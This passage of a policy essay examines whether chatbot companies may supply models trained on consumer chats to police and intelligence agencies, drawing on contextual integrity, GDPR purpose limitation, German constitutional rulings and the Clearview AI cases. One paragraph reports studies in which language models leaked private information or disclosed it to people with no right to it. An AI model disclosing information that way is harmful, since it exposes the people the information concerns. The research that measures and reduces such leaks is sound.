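A trainee counsellor reads several thousand diaries that people have donated for teaching. Years later, she has forgotten every name but is unusually good at reading people, and an intelligence agency hires her as an analyst. Few would say that she needs the diarists' permission to take the job. Premise 3 fails here because hiring her does not give the agency information about the diarists. Feldman's distinction between storing information and learning from it supports the same conclusion.

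Proponents can reply that she is one person who reads one message at a time, can refuse an assignment, and has a strong interest in choosing her own work. A company can copy a model thousands of times, and no copy has a career to protect. These differences are a good reason to treat models more strictly than people, but they would be just as good a reason if both had learned from published novels. They justify limits on what the agency does with the model, regardless of the diarists' purpose.

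Suppose the company retrained its model without the woman's chats and the new model behaved exactly the same way. Then even the broad claim in premise 2 would be false for her, because the company gained nothing from her in particular. The same is probably true of almost any other user considered alone.

But the company could not remove all its users' chats and get the same model. Proponents can compare this with an election, in which one vote rarely changes the result, although the votes together decide it. They can add that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule applies to the whole dataset, so nobody has to prove an individual contribution. On this argument, a regulator could enforce the rule on behalf of all the users, but the woman could not complain that the agency benefits from *her* words. She could still object to the training itself if the company was already planning to serve the agency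 when it trained the model.

A police officer with an ordinary account asks the public chatbot to summarise a suspect's posts. The company delivers no weights and makes no special version. Premise 3 is weak here because the agency receives only what any subscriber gets. It is also hard to argue that the model gives agencies special power, since the suspect can use the same chatbot.

The proponents' best reply is that the officer adds police files and the power to arrest people. United Nations University's *Privacy Invasive Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models Uncovered* warns that law enforcement or intelligence officers could quickly and secretly infer an anonymous commenter's ethnicity. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule covers use as well as transfer, so it would apply to this officer. Ruschemeier also says that state law enforcement is an entirely different purpose from the one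 people have in mind when they supply health data.

The company would then have to police its customers' requests, which is difficult because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, their method consists of summaries, searches and rankings that look harmless one at a time. A ban on all police accounts would be easier to enforce, but it would also stop an officer from using the chatbot to correct spelling in a letter. If the rule covers only government variants, an agency can get much the same help from the public product.

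Suppose a small refugee community writes to a chatbot in a dialect that rarely appears on the web, and the model learns almost all of its skill with the dialect from these chats. An intelligence agency then buys the model to read intercepted messages in that dialect. The company could demonstrate the connection by repeating the last stage of training without the chats and testing how much of the dialect the model still understood. The broad claim in premise 2 is strongest in a case like this.

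The weak point is premise 4, which assumes that the change of purpose needs permission from some law. The GDPR doesn't require permission here, because a grasp of grammar and idiom is not information about an identifiable person, and the GDPR gives the community no collective right over its language. The agency could also have hired a native speaker, as agencies often do.

The proponents' answer is strongest in this case. The model could read everything the agency intercepts, which a hired speaker could not. The people who supplied the data are also the people the agency will watch, so the premises about trust and power apply to the same group. The results from Reddit add a further danger, because a model that knows the dialect can also recognise its speakers when they write anonymously. These points make a good case for a new collective right or a ban on this use, although members of the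 group might disagree, since some would want an emergency service or an asylum lawyer to have the same skill.

### Models without a single purpose

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule suits a depression detector, which does one thing. The EU's AI Act, however, defines large generative models partly by their range, and Recital 99 mentions their capacity for "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (*Recital 99 Example of AI model with general-purpose*, ai-act-law.eu).

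Applied literally, the rule would leave such a model with almost nothing to do. If a developer draws on k sources, and Pᵢ is the set of purposes for which source i was collected, the model may serve only the purposes that all the sources share:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ

Adding a source can shrink the set of permitted uses but not enlarge it, so a model trained on support chats, recipe reviews and court reports would have few, if any. But if the purpose that counts is the scraping company's, a sale to an army would comply with the rule, because the company collected everything to build a general-purpose model. The proposal does not settle which purpose counts when people post something for one reason and a scraper takes it for another.

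Proponents can relax the rule. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier require only that the dataset's purpose be compatible with the model's, which brings back a test like the one in Article 6(4). They consider that test weak because companies apply it to themselves, so an outside authority would have to decide. A researcher at HIIG, a German internet and society research institute, argues more generally that purpose limitation leaves innovators enough room to adapt it to their projects and risks. That may be true of a company with a definite product in mind, but a general-purpose model would still have no definite purpose.

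The other objection is that the rule would block useful reuse. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want models that come from research data to stay within research. If the hospital's consent form had listed only research, an ordinary clinic could not use the depression detector to treat patients, although most volunteers would presumably want it to. A charity that advises refugees could face the same obstacle with a model trained on consumer chats. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that protection encourages people to contribute data. This is plausible for medical volunteers, who can decline to take part, but less so for chatbot users, most of whom do not think of themselves as contributing anything.

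A list of permitted and forbidden uses would avoid much of this trouble. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data, forbids using the data for advertising or for credit and insurance contracts, and allows purposes such as education and health research. Ruschemeier calls this approach rudimentary but thinks it should extend beyond health. A similar list for general-purpose models could forbid rating asylum seekers and identifying anonymous critics but allow translation. It would protect the woman's brother from the border police without anyone having to establish what the model had learned from her.

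## Contextual integrity applied to the transfer

Premise 3 of the case against the transfer is that supplying a consumer-trained model to a security agency creates a new and inappropriate flow of information. Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, does not depend on whether the weights are personal data in law, so an opponent might hope to use it against the transfer of learned abilities too. The theory leads to fairly clear conclusions about the woman's conversation and about what an agency writes in her brother's file, but not about the weights that connect them.

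### Norms and flows

Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, which existing theories of privacy could not explain satisfactorily. It builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of different spheres, each with its own principles of justice. The early version had two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a given setting. In a medical setting, for example, people may appropriately discuss their physical condition but not their salary (Zimmer 2005, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*). Norms of distribution govern how information may move from one party to another.

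Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. Consent, confidentiality, payment and a judge's warrant can be transmission principles. When a patient tells a doctor about a symptom in confidence, the patient is both sender and subject. If the doctor then sells the same fact to the patient's employer, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle change.

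Under contextual integrity, an information flow that breaks a settled norm is presumed to violate privacy. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) gives an example close to the transfer considered here, in which the US Census Bureau passes its raw data to the immigration service. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of settled norms because they tend to reflect a compromise among many interests, but concedes that critics may find this naive, since some customs survive only because they suit powerful people.

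A new flow can therefore still be legitimate. Nissenbaum compares it with the old practice by looking at the interests of the people it affects, at ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and at the purposes of the setting. The last consideration distinguishes the theory. Medical confidentiality spares patients embarrassment, but it also serves the purpose of medicine, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can harm other people's health as well as their own. By the same reasoning, it may be appropriate to tell health officials about an infectious disease even if the patient objects.

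### Secrecy, control and purpose

In Nissenbaum's theory, the woman in Germany loses no privacy by telling a chatbot about her debts, and a taxpayer loses none by declaring earnings to the tax office. If privacy meant secrecy, every disclosure would reduce it, and security would always require some loss of privacy.

Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many, though it would settle most disputes if privacy meant control. Clicking to agree cannot make an inappropriate flow appropriate, and some flows are appropriate without anyone's consent. The lack of valid consent to security use in the companies' consumer terms therefore does not settle whether premise 3 is true.

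Purpose limitation is closer to contextual integrity. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), which applies the theory to AI systems that remember users between sessions, concludes that the legal idea of purpose captures only part of what the theory's parameters describe. Purpose limitation also starts from the company's declared purposes, which it can broaden by editing a notice, whereas contextual integrity starts from the social norms of the setting, which the company cannot change so easily.

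An organisation can, however, try to shape users' expectations, for example through misleading design, until a questionable flow seems normal. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (2026) summarises a talk in which Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist, described this as "context gaming". Years of headlines about chatbots in the Pentagon could have a similar effect without any company intending it.

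Unlike purpose limitation, contextual integrity does not address what a recipient does with information, because none of its five parameters describes use. When the company trains on the woman's chats, it already has them, so nothing flows to anyone new. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a parameter for use. She is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around limits on a flow by buying the firm that holds the data. Without that parameter, the theory gives little basis for objecting to the training itself.

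### The three flows

The running example contains three flows, here with the border police as the agency:

| Parameter | The conversation | Delivery of the weights | An entry in the brother's case file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The company | An analyst who uses the model |
| Recipient | The chatbot company | The border police | The officers who decide his case |
| Subject | She and her brother | Nobody identifiable, unless the model has memorized something | Her brother |
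| Type of information | Debts, an asylum claim | A grasp of everyday German, perhaps some recoverable passages | His claim, or a guess about him |
| Transmission principle | In return for help, under the consumer terms | Sale under a contract | Police powers, without his knowledge |

The conversation is the easiest to judge. People have long asked advisers about their relatives' troubles, and the usual norm is that the adviser keeps quiet about them. The brother depends on that norm because he can't protect himself by staying off the service. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the example of a woman who texts a friend about her divorce. The friend then texts someone else about it, so her secret would remain in his messages even if all of hers were deleted.

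The entry in the case file is also fairly clear if the model repeats what the sister typed. She gave the information to get help with a family problem, and it has reached officers who can use it against him, so both the recipient and the transmission principle have changed. The police may already have his claim in an asylum file, in which case the output adds little. The disclosure is serious if her account differs from the one he gave at his hearing.

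Sometimes the model will infer something instead. Nissenbaum uses the metaphor of a "data food chain" for inferences that derive more revealing information from less revealing information. Target, for example, identified pregnant customers from their purchases. It held the shopping records legitimately, but that did not give it a right to the conclusion, which Nissenbaum argues needs its own evaluation. An officer who uses the model to guess the brother's religion from his public posts therefore can't defend the guess on the grounds that the posts were public. The fault in this case lies with the officer, not with the company's use of the sister's chats.

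The delivery of the weights is the hard case. If the model has memorized a passage about the brother, the flow has a subject and a type of information, and it resembles the census example. If it hasn't, those two of the five parameters are blank. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) hold in *Position*, a paper on how AI researchers use the theory, that an analysis with a missing parameter is inconclusive. An opponent could fill the blanks with "chatbot users" and "private conversations", but those describe where the model's abilities came from, not what the police receive.

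Nissenbaum's 2019 article discusses a similar difficulty with "data primitives," such as mouse clicks and motion-sensor readings. They mean nothing to people until somebody interprets them, so no privacy norms apply to them. Model weights are also numbers without an obvious meaning, but they are derived from sentences that were meaningful to the people who wrote them.

Nissenbaum would let concern about a product affect the rules for the primitives that go into it. After terrorists had made bombs from ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the US government proposed in 2011 that anyone buying more than a set amount must register. Similarly, Americans demanded tighter limits on telephone metadata after Edward Snowden revealed what the National Security Agency did with it. By this reasoning, a dangerous product could justify stricter rules for the chats used to make it. The argument is plausible for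 a tool that rates asylum seekers, if the chats make a real difference to it, but not for one that translates letters.

Nissenbaum and three colleagues were also developing a concept called "origin", because the type of information might no longer be a reliable basis for limits. Origin would fill the blanks in the table, since the model's abilities come partly from private conversations. But it would need a cut-off, because the skill of the counsellor who learned from donated diaries also comes from private writing.

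Until somebody supplies one, the article's most useful point may be that those who process the data should bear the burden of proof. Before delivering the weights, the company would have to show that the result will do no harm and will meet people's expectations, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. At the 2026 symposium, Yeh, Hanley and Shvartzshnaider raised the same problem about a medical model trained on sleep recordings, because its later uses may be unknown when the patients are recorded.

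### Whether an agency is an appropriate recipient

Nissenbaum allows a practice to be evaluated directly by interests, values and purposes when there is no earlier practice to compare it with. Supporters of the transfer have a respectable case on all three.

Defenders of the transfer can begin with the agency's mandate. In a democracy, elected legislators create the police and the armed forces, fund them and define their powers. Courts and parliamentary committees oversee them, whereas most companies that buy a chatbot have no such oversight. Defence also benefits everyone in a country, including the consumers whose chats improved the model, and no individual can be excluded from it or provide it alone. The duty to report infectious diseases rests on similar reasoning. Sophia Wushanley argued at the 2026 symposium that privacy is one good among several, and that public safety and other values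 can sometimes justify losing some of it.

Supporters can add that the product is openly available, so an agency with an ordinary subscription gets only what students, advertisers and criminals get. This argument doesn't cover custom models that refuse fewer requests, because the public can't buy them.

The most obvious reply is that an agency has more power than a company over the people who supplied the data. The border police can detain the woman's brother, which is more serious than a company irritating her with advertisements. Nissenbaum's theory accounts for such differences because it defines recipients by their roles. In one of her examples, it matters whether a fellow protester or a police camera notices someone at a rally. This reply is strongest where the agency receives information about a person and not just a skill.

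Oversight may also be weaker in practice than on paper, and a mandate means little to users who can't find out what it covers. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* accuses governments of using national security law to avoid scrutiny, and calls for their contracts with companies to be public.

Authorisation by voters means even less to foreigners. Chatbot companies collect conversations from all over the world, but the voters who authorise a US agency are American. Privacy International objects that the companies mainly promise to protect Americans. It cites OpenAI's amended agreement with the Pentagon, which rules out intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The woman in Germany has no vote over a US agency, although she may benefit from an allied country's defence. The German border police answer to a parliament that she can help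 elect if she is a citizen, but her brother can't because he is an asylum seeker.

The last reply concerns chilled speech, and it fits the theory best because it depends on the purpose of the setting. People who believe that their chats help the police may leave out whatever matters most, such as an expired visa or a violent relative, and then get worse advice. This could happen even if the model's weights contain no information about anyone. Because the harm comes from the belief, a company might reduce it by truthfully explaining what an agency does and does not receive.

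There is little evidence for such an effect. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, who on average doubted that their chats would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances, which counts against a strong general effect. But the survey included only people who used ChatGPT at least once a month, so it missed anyone whom fear had driven away. Few respondents are likely to have had as much to fear from a government as an asylum seeker does.

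### What people accept

Tran and colleagues also tested which uses of chats people find appropriate. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated the appropriateness of each from 0 to 100, for a total of 9,000 ratings. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether anyone had told the user or asked for consent.

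Who received the chats made almost no difference. A government agency scored 0.2 points lower than a hospital. Compared with improving users' experience, fighting terrorism scored 1.4 points lower and training future AI models 0.4 points lower. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the margin of error suggests that the real gap between the government agency and the hospital is at most about 2.5 points. Respondents cared more about procedure. Scores fell by 4.2 points when respondents weren't told about the collection, 2.0 when identifying details were left in, and 1.4 when the chats weren't anonymized.

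This result does not show that respondents approved of government use. The average rating was 37.6, and even the reference scenario scored only about 41, below the neutral point of 50. In that scenario, a hospital received anonymized chats and consent had been requested in advance, though the scenario did not specify whether the respondent had agreed. People disliked nearly every scenario, which left little room for the recipient to affect the ratings. The scenarios also described sharing the conversations themselves, and people might have rated sharing a model trained on them quite differently.

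The result of Tran and colleagues' survey conflicts with earlier work. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she did with Kirsten Martin, a business ethicist, in which all five parameters affected people's judgements. Respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey might have skimmed the later scenarios, or they might regard chats as so personal that any outside recipient is unwelcome. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

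Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi asked 598 people about AI-generated information about them going to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report that people found it more appropriate to pass on inferences about their present circumstances than predictions about a distant future, especially on matters of identity and major life events. A border police tool that predicts what an asylum seeker will do makes the kind of inference they found less appropriate to share. Ece Gumusel and Sanfilippo found that 500 people who rated 96 scenarios involving language models differed widely in their ratings, so a company that refers to "users' expectations" may be averaging over people who disagree.

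### How AI researchers use the theory

Surveys like these are also part of a dispute about whether AI researchers apply the theory properly. Brown and colleagues took the strictest position, arguing that a model preserves privacy only if nobody's text can appear, or be inferred, outside the context in which its writer expected it. Filters can't guarantee this because people phrase secrets in countless ways. Differential privacy can't either, because it protects separate records, while a secret may be spread across many people's messages. They concluded that developers should train only on text that its writers intended for the public, which does not necessarily include every post that anyone can read.

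On this view, the company should never have trained on the woman's chats, whoever bought the model. Brown and colleagues describe a real case in which Crisis Text Line, a helpline for people in distress, shared data from its conversations to help a company train models for customer service. That data moved between organisations, whereas the border police receive only the weights. Brown and colleagues' standard prohibits the delivery if the police can recover or infer something from the weights, but it doesn't explain what is wrong if they can't.

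Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine studies that used contextual integrity to evaluate language models. Seven described information flows with all five parameters, but none checked them against actual privacy norms, and none mentioned evaluating whether a flow that breaks a norm might be legitimate. Some studies treated laws as norms, although taking a stranger's photograph on a train can be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Others relied on survey answers, which record preferences rather than norms. People may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves the purposes of health care.

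This criticism applies to both sides of the argument about premise 3. An opponent can't show that the transfer is inappropriate by citing Tran and colleagues' low ratings, and a company can't show that it is appropriate by citing a statute that permits it. Surveys are still a useful starting point, and they can reveal where law and opinion differ, which is why *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) compared parents' views on data from internet-connected toys with US children's privacy law.

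Engineers have mostly worked on the narrower problem of whether a model respects the context of information it has been given. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises an earlier test, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of interactions. It adds tests for information about several people at once, as in the brother's case. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had models play two people in conversation, one of whom held private information that the other wanted. The models told people who needed to know, but also people who had no right to the information. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures on PrivacyLens without making the model less useful.

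In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) doubt that one safeguard can suit every use of a general model. They reviewed 31 papers and 11 tools for protecting what users type, and found that more than three-quarters of the papers and all the tools aimed to cover every use. They recommend deploying models for specific applications instead. An agency variant built for one task would at least have a definite setting, with norms that somebody could write down and check.

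The tests measure what a model discloses and to whom, so they are relevant to the entry in the brother's case file but not to whether the company should have supplied the model. Their results also depend on whose norms the testers chose. A developer could train the consumer version to withhold an asylum claim from a stranger and the agency's version to give it to any officer who asks, and both could pass a test written for their own users.

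## European rulings on reusing commercial data for security

An inappropriate flow of information can still be lawful. Premise 4 is that no law permits a company to reuse data from a consumer product for security work. No European court appears to have ruled on the sale of a model trained on consumer data to a security agency. The nearest rulings concern census forms, airline bookings, phone records, police files and photographs scraped from the web.

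### Which law applies to whom

The GDPR covers the chatbot company and the ministry that translates letters. Police forces come under the Law Enforcement Directive when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or protect public security. The EU adopted the directive alongside the GDPR in 2016, and each member state applies it through its own statutes. Article 4 states the purpose limitation rule in almost the same words as the GDPR, but it lets a police force use data for a different law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. Unlike a company, the force does not have to consider what people expected when they supplied the data.

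The directive is stricter in other ways. Police may process special categories of data only where strictly necessary, and they may not base a decision that seriously harms someone on automated processing alone unless a law allows it and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

Neither law covers a national intelligence service doing its own work. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and the GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. National defence is also excluded. The country's constitution, its intelligence statutes and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

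| Who holds the model | Main law | When it may use personal data for a new purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | GDPR | With consent, under a law that allows it, or if the purposes are compatible |
| Translating ministry | GDPR | The same |
| Border police deciding on entry | Generally GDPR | The same |
| Border police investigating smugglers | Law Enforcement Directive, through national law | If a law authorises it and the use is necessary and proportionate |
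| German intelligence service | German statutes and constitution | If it meets the constitutional test described below |
| Foreign intelligence service | Its own country's law | Depends on the country |

If the company delivers identical weights to all of these customers, and the weights can reproduce the sentence about the brother's asylum hearing in Chemnitz, the company has to justify each delivery under the GDPR. The border police may switch legal regimes between two prompts, depending on whether an officer is checking a visa or looking for a smuggler. EU law does not restrict what the intelligence service does with the sentence. The strictest rule on reuse therefore applies to the company, which often cannot see what its customers do with the model, while the agencies that could harm the brother have more freedom.

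### The German rulings

German constitutional law fills part of this gap, because it binds every German authority, including the intelligence services. Its rules on purpose come from a 1983 case about a census statute that also let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed the census but struck down the use of the answers for the registers. It derived a right to informational self-determination from the constitution, under which people can decide in principle who learns what about them. The state may limit this right only through a statute that defines the purpose precisely, and it may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has yet to decide.

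The court made an exception for statistics. It accepted that nobody can define their purpose narrowly in advance, since their value lies in serving many uses. But it required early anonymisation and a strict separation between the statisticians and the rest of the administration.

A chatbot company could reasonably compare its model's grasp of everyday German to a statistic, since both condense many people's answers into something of general use. But the court accepted open-ended purposes only if no official could use an answer against the person who gave it. A model that can reproduce the brother's hearing date for a border officer does not meet that condition.

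The test for changing a purpose comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016*. Germany had given its federal criminal police powers to fight international terrorism by bugging homes, searching computers remotely and tapping phones. Lawyers, journalists, a doctor, a psychologist and members of parliament challenged these powers. The court accepted the aim but found many of the provisions unconstitutional, including rules on passing the data to other authorities.

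According to the judgment, an authority stays within the original purpose if it uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests. Any other use changes the purpose and needs its own justification. The court now asks whether the constitution would allow the state to collect the data again, by comparably intrusive means, for the new purpose. Information from a phone tap in a terrorism case cannot be used to pursue petty theft, because petty theft would not justify a phone tap. The court had previously asked whether the new use was "incompatible" with the old one, much as the GDPR does. The data must also provide a specific lead in the individual case. Reuse of data from bugged homes or searched computers must meet the same danger threshold as the original collection.

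The test is whether the new purpose is weighty enough. The court said that a transfer is not ruled out in principle just because the receiving body lacks the power to collect the data itself. The court also compared a transfer to a double door, since one statute must allow the sender to release the data and another must allow the recipient to receive and use it. A chatbot company is not a German authority, so the constitutional test does not apply directly to its release of the data, which the GDPR governs. The border police need a statute that allows them to receive and use the data.

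Justice Eichberger dissented, arguing that the majority had set excessive requirements for using data after collection. The majority replied that purpose limitation would mean practically nothing in public security unless the new purpose had to be comparably weighty.

In its 2020 *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* order, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the test to data sharing between police and intelligence services. It added that data mining in a shared database makes the interference with people's rights more serious.

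The most useful ruling for AI is the Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 decision on police software, which the court summarises in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, to search across previously separate databases thousands of times a year. Hamburg had passed a law nearly identical to Hesse's but had not used it. The court held both laws unconstitutional.

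The court applied the 2016 test to the stored data. It treated automated analysis as a separate interference that purpose limitation alone may not justify, because the analysis can produce new knowledge about a person, sometimes close to a full profile. How serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data, the method, the risk of error and discrimination, and how hard it is to retrace the software's conclusions. If the law does not limit the data or methods, police may use automated analysis only against an identifiable danger to something as important as life or liberty. If the analysis reveals no more than officers could realistically have found out by slower means, purpose limitation may be enough.

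A model that translates a letter the police already hold probably falls into the mild category. A model that reads migrants' files and messages and rates each person does not, and its conclusions are very hard to retrace. The court also judged the laws by what they permitted, not by what the software could do at the time, so a state could not defend a broad power by promising to use its model only for summaries. The factors that determine severity do not include the software's training data, so the ruling would restrict the border police equally whatever data their model was trained on.

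*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes the wave of new police-analysis laws that has since followed in Germany at federal and state level. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-rights organisation that brought the 2023 case, summarises the litigation in *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. In February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint about North Rhine-Westphalia's law, which the state had by then rewritten. Complaints about Bavaria's law and Hesse's revised one are pending. The Hesse case may reach questions closer to foundation models, because the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, addressed both outside data sources and AI training in its statement to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026).

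Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that merging police data into a permanent pool is already a serious interference before anyone runs an analysis. This objection concerns identifiable records of suspects, victims and witnesses. An opponent of the transfer could therefore apply it to delivering a model that no one has yet prompted, but only for whatever personal data the weights retain.

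According to GFF (2026), federal draft laws from April would allow data to flow in the other direction too, by letting the authorities pass police data to private companies for AI training. The 2016 test would apply directly, since the state would be changing the purpose of data it had collected.

### Airlines, phone companies and self-learning systems

The Court of Justice first considered the reuse of commercial data for security in case C-317/04, decided in 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines to give its border agency access to their reservation records. The European Commission declared American protection of the records adequate, and the Council concluded an agreement with the United States. The European Parliament challenged both measures, and the Court annulled them.

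The airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, but the Court looked at the purpose of the transfer, which was public security. The Commission could not base its decision on the data protection directive of the time, because the directive excluded public security. The Court did not rule on the privacy complaint. By the same logic, data protection law would not cover a chatbot company's transfer of personal data to a security agency, because the agency's purpose is security.

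The GDPR and a 2020 judgment of the EU Court of Justice largely prevent governments from avoiding EU law by citing national security when they order companies to hand over data. The judgment, in case C-623/17, brought by the campaign group Privacy International, concerned a British law that allowed ministers to order phone companies to give intelligence agencies bulk records of calls and locations. The British government argued that national security put this outside EU law. The Court disagreed because the companies were doing the processing, and it noted that the GDPR's exclusion for crime and public security covers only the authorities themselves. It then held that EU law forbids the general and indiscriminate transmission of such data to intelligence agencies, since it affects people with no connection to any threat.

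An AI company therefore cannot claim its customer's exemption. The ban on bulk transmission is harder to apply to a model, because it concerned phone records that the state compelled companies to supply, whereas the sale of a model is voluntary and gives the agency at most a small, unknown number of recoverable passages from the training data. The Court also left agencies a way to avoid the directive on electronic communications. If a state collects data itself, without imposing duties on service providers, national law governs instead.

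In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court examined an EU directive under which airlines send passenger records to police units, which compare them with databases and "pre-determined" criteria for spotting suspects. The Court upheld the directive only by reading it narrowly. States may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel, and they may not add other purposes, as Belgium had done by letting its security services use the records for monitoring.

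The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It added that because such systems are opaque, it may be impossible to know why a program flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. On review, at least five out of every six people the automated checks had flagged turned out to be false positives.

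A deployed language model does not satisfy the requirement that criteria be set in advance, because no official wrote down the criteria by which it would rate a passenger. It is also opaque. A company could argue that the model complies because its weights stay fixed until somebody replaces them. That is a fair reading of the words about systems that change themselves, but it resolves neither problem. The judgment interprets one directive on passenger records, but a national court would probably find its reasoning persuasive for a border police tool that rates migrants.

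In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. On a preliminary assessment, the court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. The case concerned Meta's development of its own AI, so the decision does little to help a company defend a later sale to a security agency.

### Clearview AI

The closest European precedent concerns Clearview AI, an American company that built a product from ordinary people's online data and sold it to the police. According to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview's programs copy photographs of faces from public web pages, often with a link to the source or the name of a social media profile. An algorithm turns each face into a set of numbers (vectors), which Clearview stores in a searchable database of tens of billions of images.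 A customer uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with their sources. British customers made 721 searches in a trial that ended in March 2020.

European regulators have repeatedly found the company in breach of data protection law:

| Country | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | 2021 | Order to delete the numerical template of one complainant's face |
| Sweden | 2021 | Fine of 2.5 million kronor on the Swedish police, for using Clearview |
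| Italy | 2022 | €20 million and an order to delete |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million and an enforcement notice |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million and an order to delete |
| France | 2022–23 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with further penalties threatened |

Italy's regulator found a breach of purpose limitation, among other things. The French regulator reasoned that people who post photographs do not reasonably expect a company to feed them into a facial recognition system that states could use for policing. The complaint about consumer chats is very similar. The Swedish decision matters to buyers because it punished a police force for using a tool somebody else had built.

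Clearview's main defence in Britain was that the regulator lacked jurisdiction. It served only foreign agencies, it argued, so regulating it would amount to regulating foreign states. A lower tribunal accepted in 2023 that the case fell outside the GDPR. The Upper Tribunal set that decision aside in October 2025, holding that the exclusion for activities outside EU law protects powers that member states have reserved to themselves and does not cover a private company that sells services to a state.

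Clearview also argued that its work merged with its customers' work at the moment of a search. The tribunal found that the tasks were separate, since the customer uploads a picture and Clearview searches the database. The separation is even clearer with a model that an agency hosts itself, because the company trains and delivers the weights and the agency writes the prompts.

The last dispute was over the GDPR's territorial reach. The GDPR covers a company outside Europe if its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour in Europe, and the tribunal held that this applies even if someone else does the monitoring. A chatbot company outside Europe would have less room to dispute coverage, because offering its service directly to people in Europe is enough to bring its processing of their chats under the GDPR.

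Clearview appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. One of the three grounds is whether processing for foreign state customers falls outside the law. There appears to be no judgment yet. If Clearview loses, the case returns to the lower tribunal for a decision on the merits, more than four years after the fine.

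EU regulators have fined Clearview almost €96 million in total, and none of them has announced that the company paid. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Chatbot companies have European offices, subscribers and bank accounts, so a regulator could collect fines from them far more easily than from Clearview.

Clearview's database, unlike a foundation model, contains a separate entry for each face, and a search is meant to return a particular person. Hamburg's regulator could therefore order the company to delete one man's template. No regulator could order the deletion of one person's contribution to a model's weights in the same way, and outside memorized passages there may be nothing about that person to delete. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that a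 deletion order could end its business. A similar order against a foundation model would be more drastic, because people who use it for recipes and homework would lose it too.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of photographs, the method Clearview used. The Act has no similar ban on selling a chatbot's model to the police.

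### Laws that allow security reuse

Premise 4 is false as a general statement, because the GDPR lets national law authorise incompatible uses of data for security, and several countries have passed such laws. Section 24 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets a private company use personal data for a new purpose if this is necessary to prevent threats to state or public security or to prosecute crimes, unless the person's interests outweigh that need. If the woman's chats revealed a planned attack, the company could give them to the police, but sharing her asylum claim would still require an exception under Article 9.

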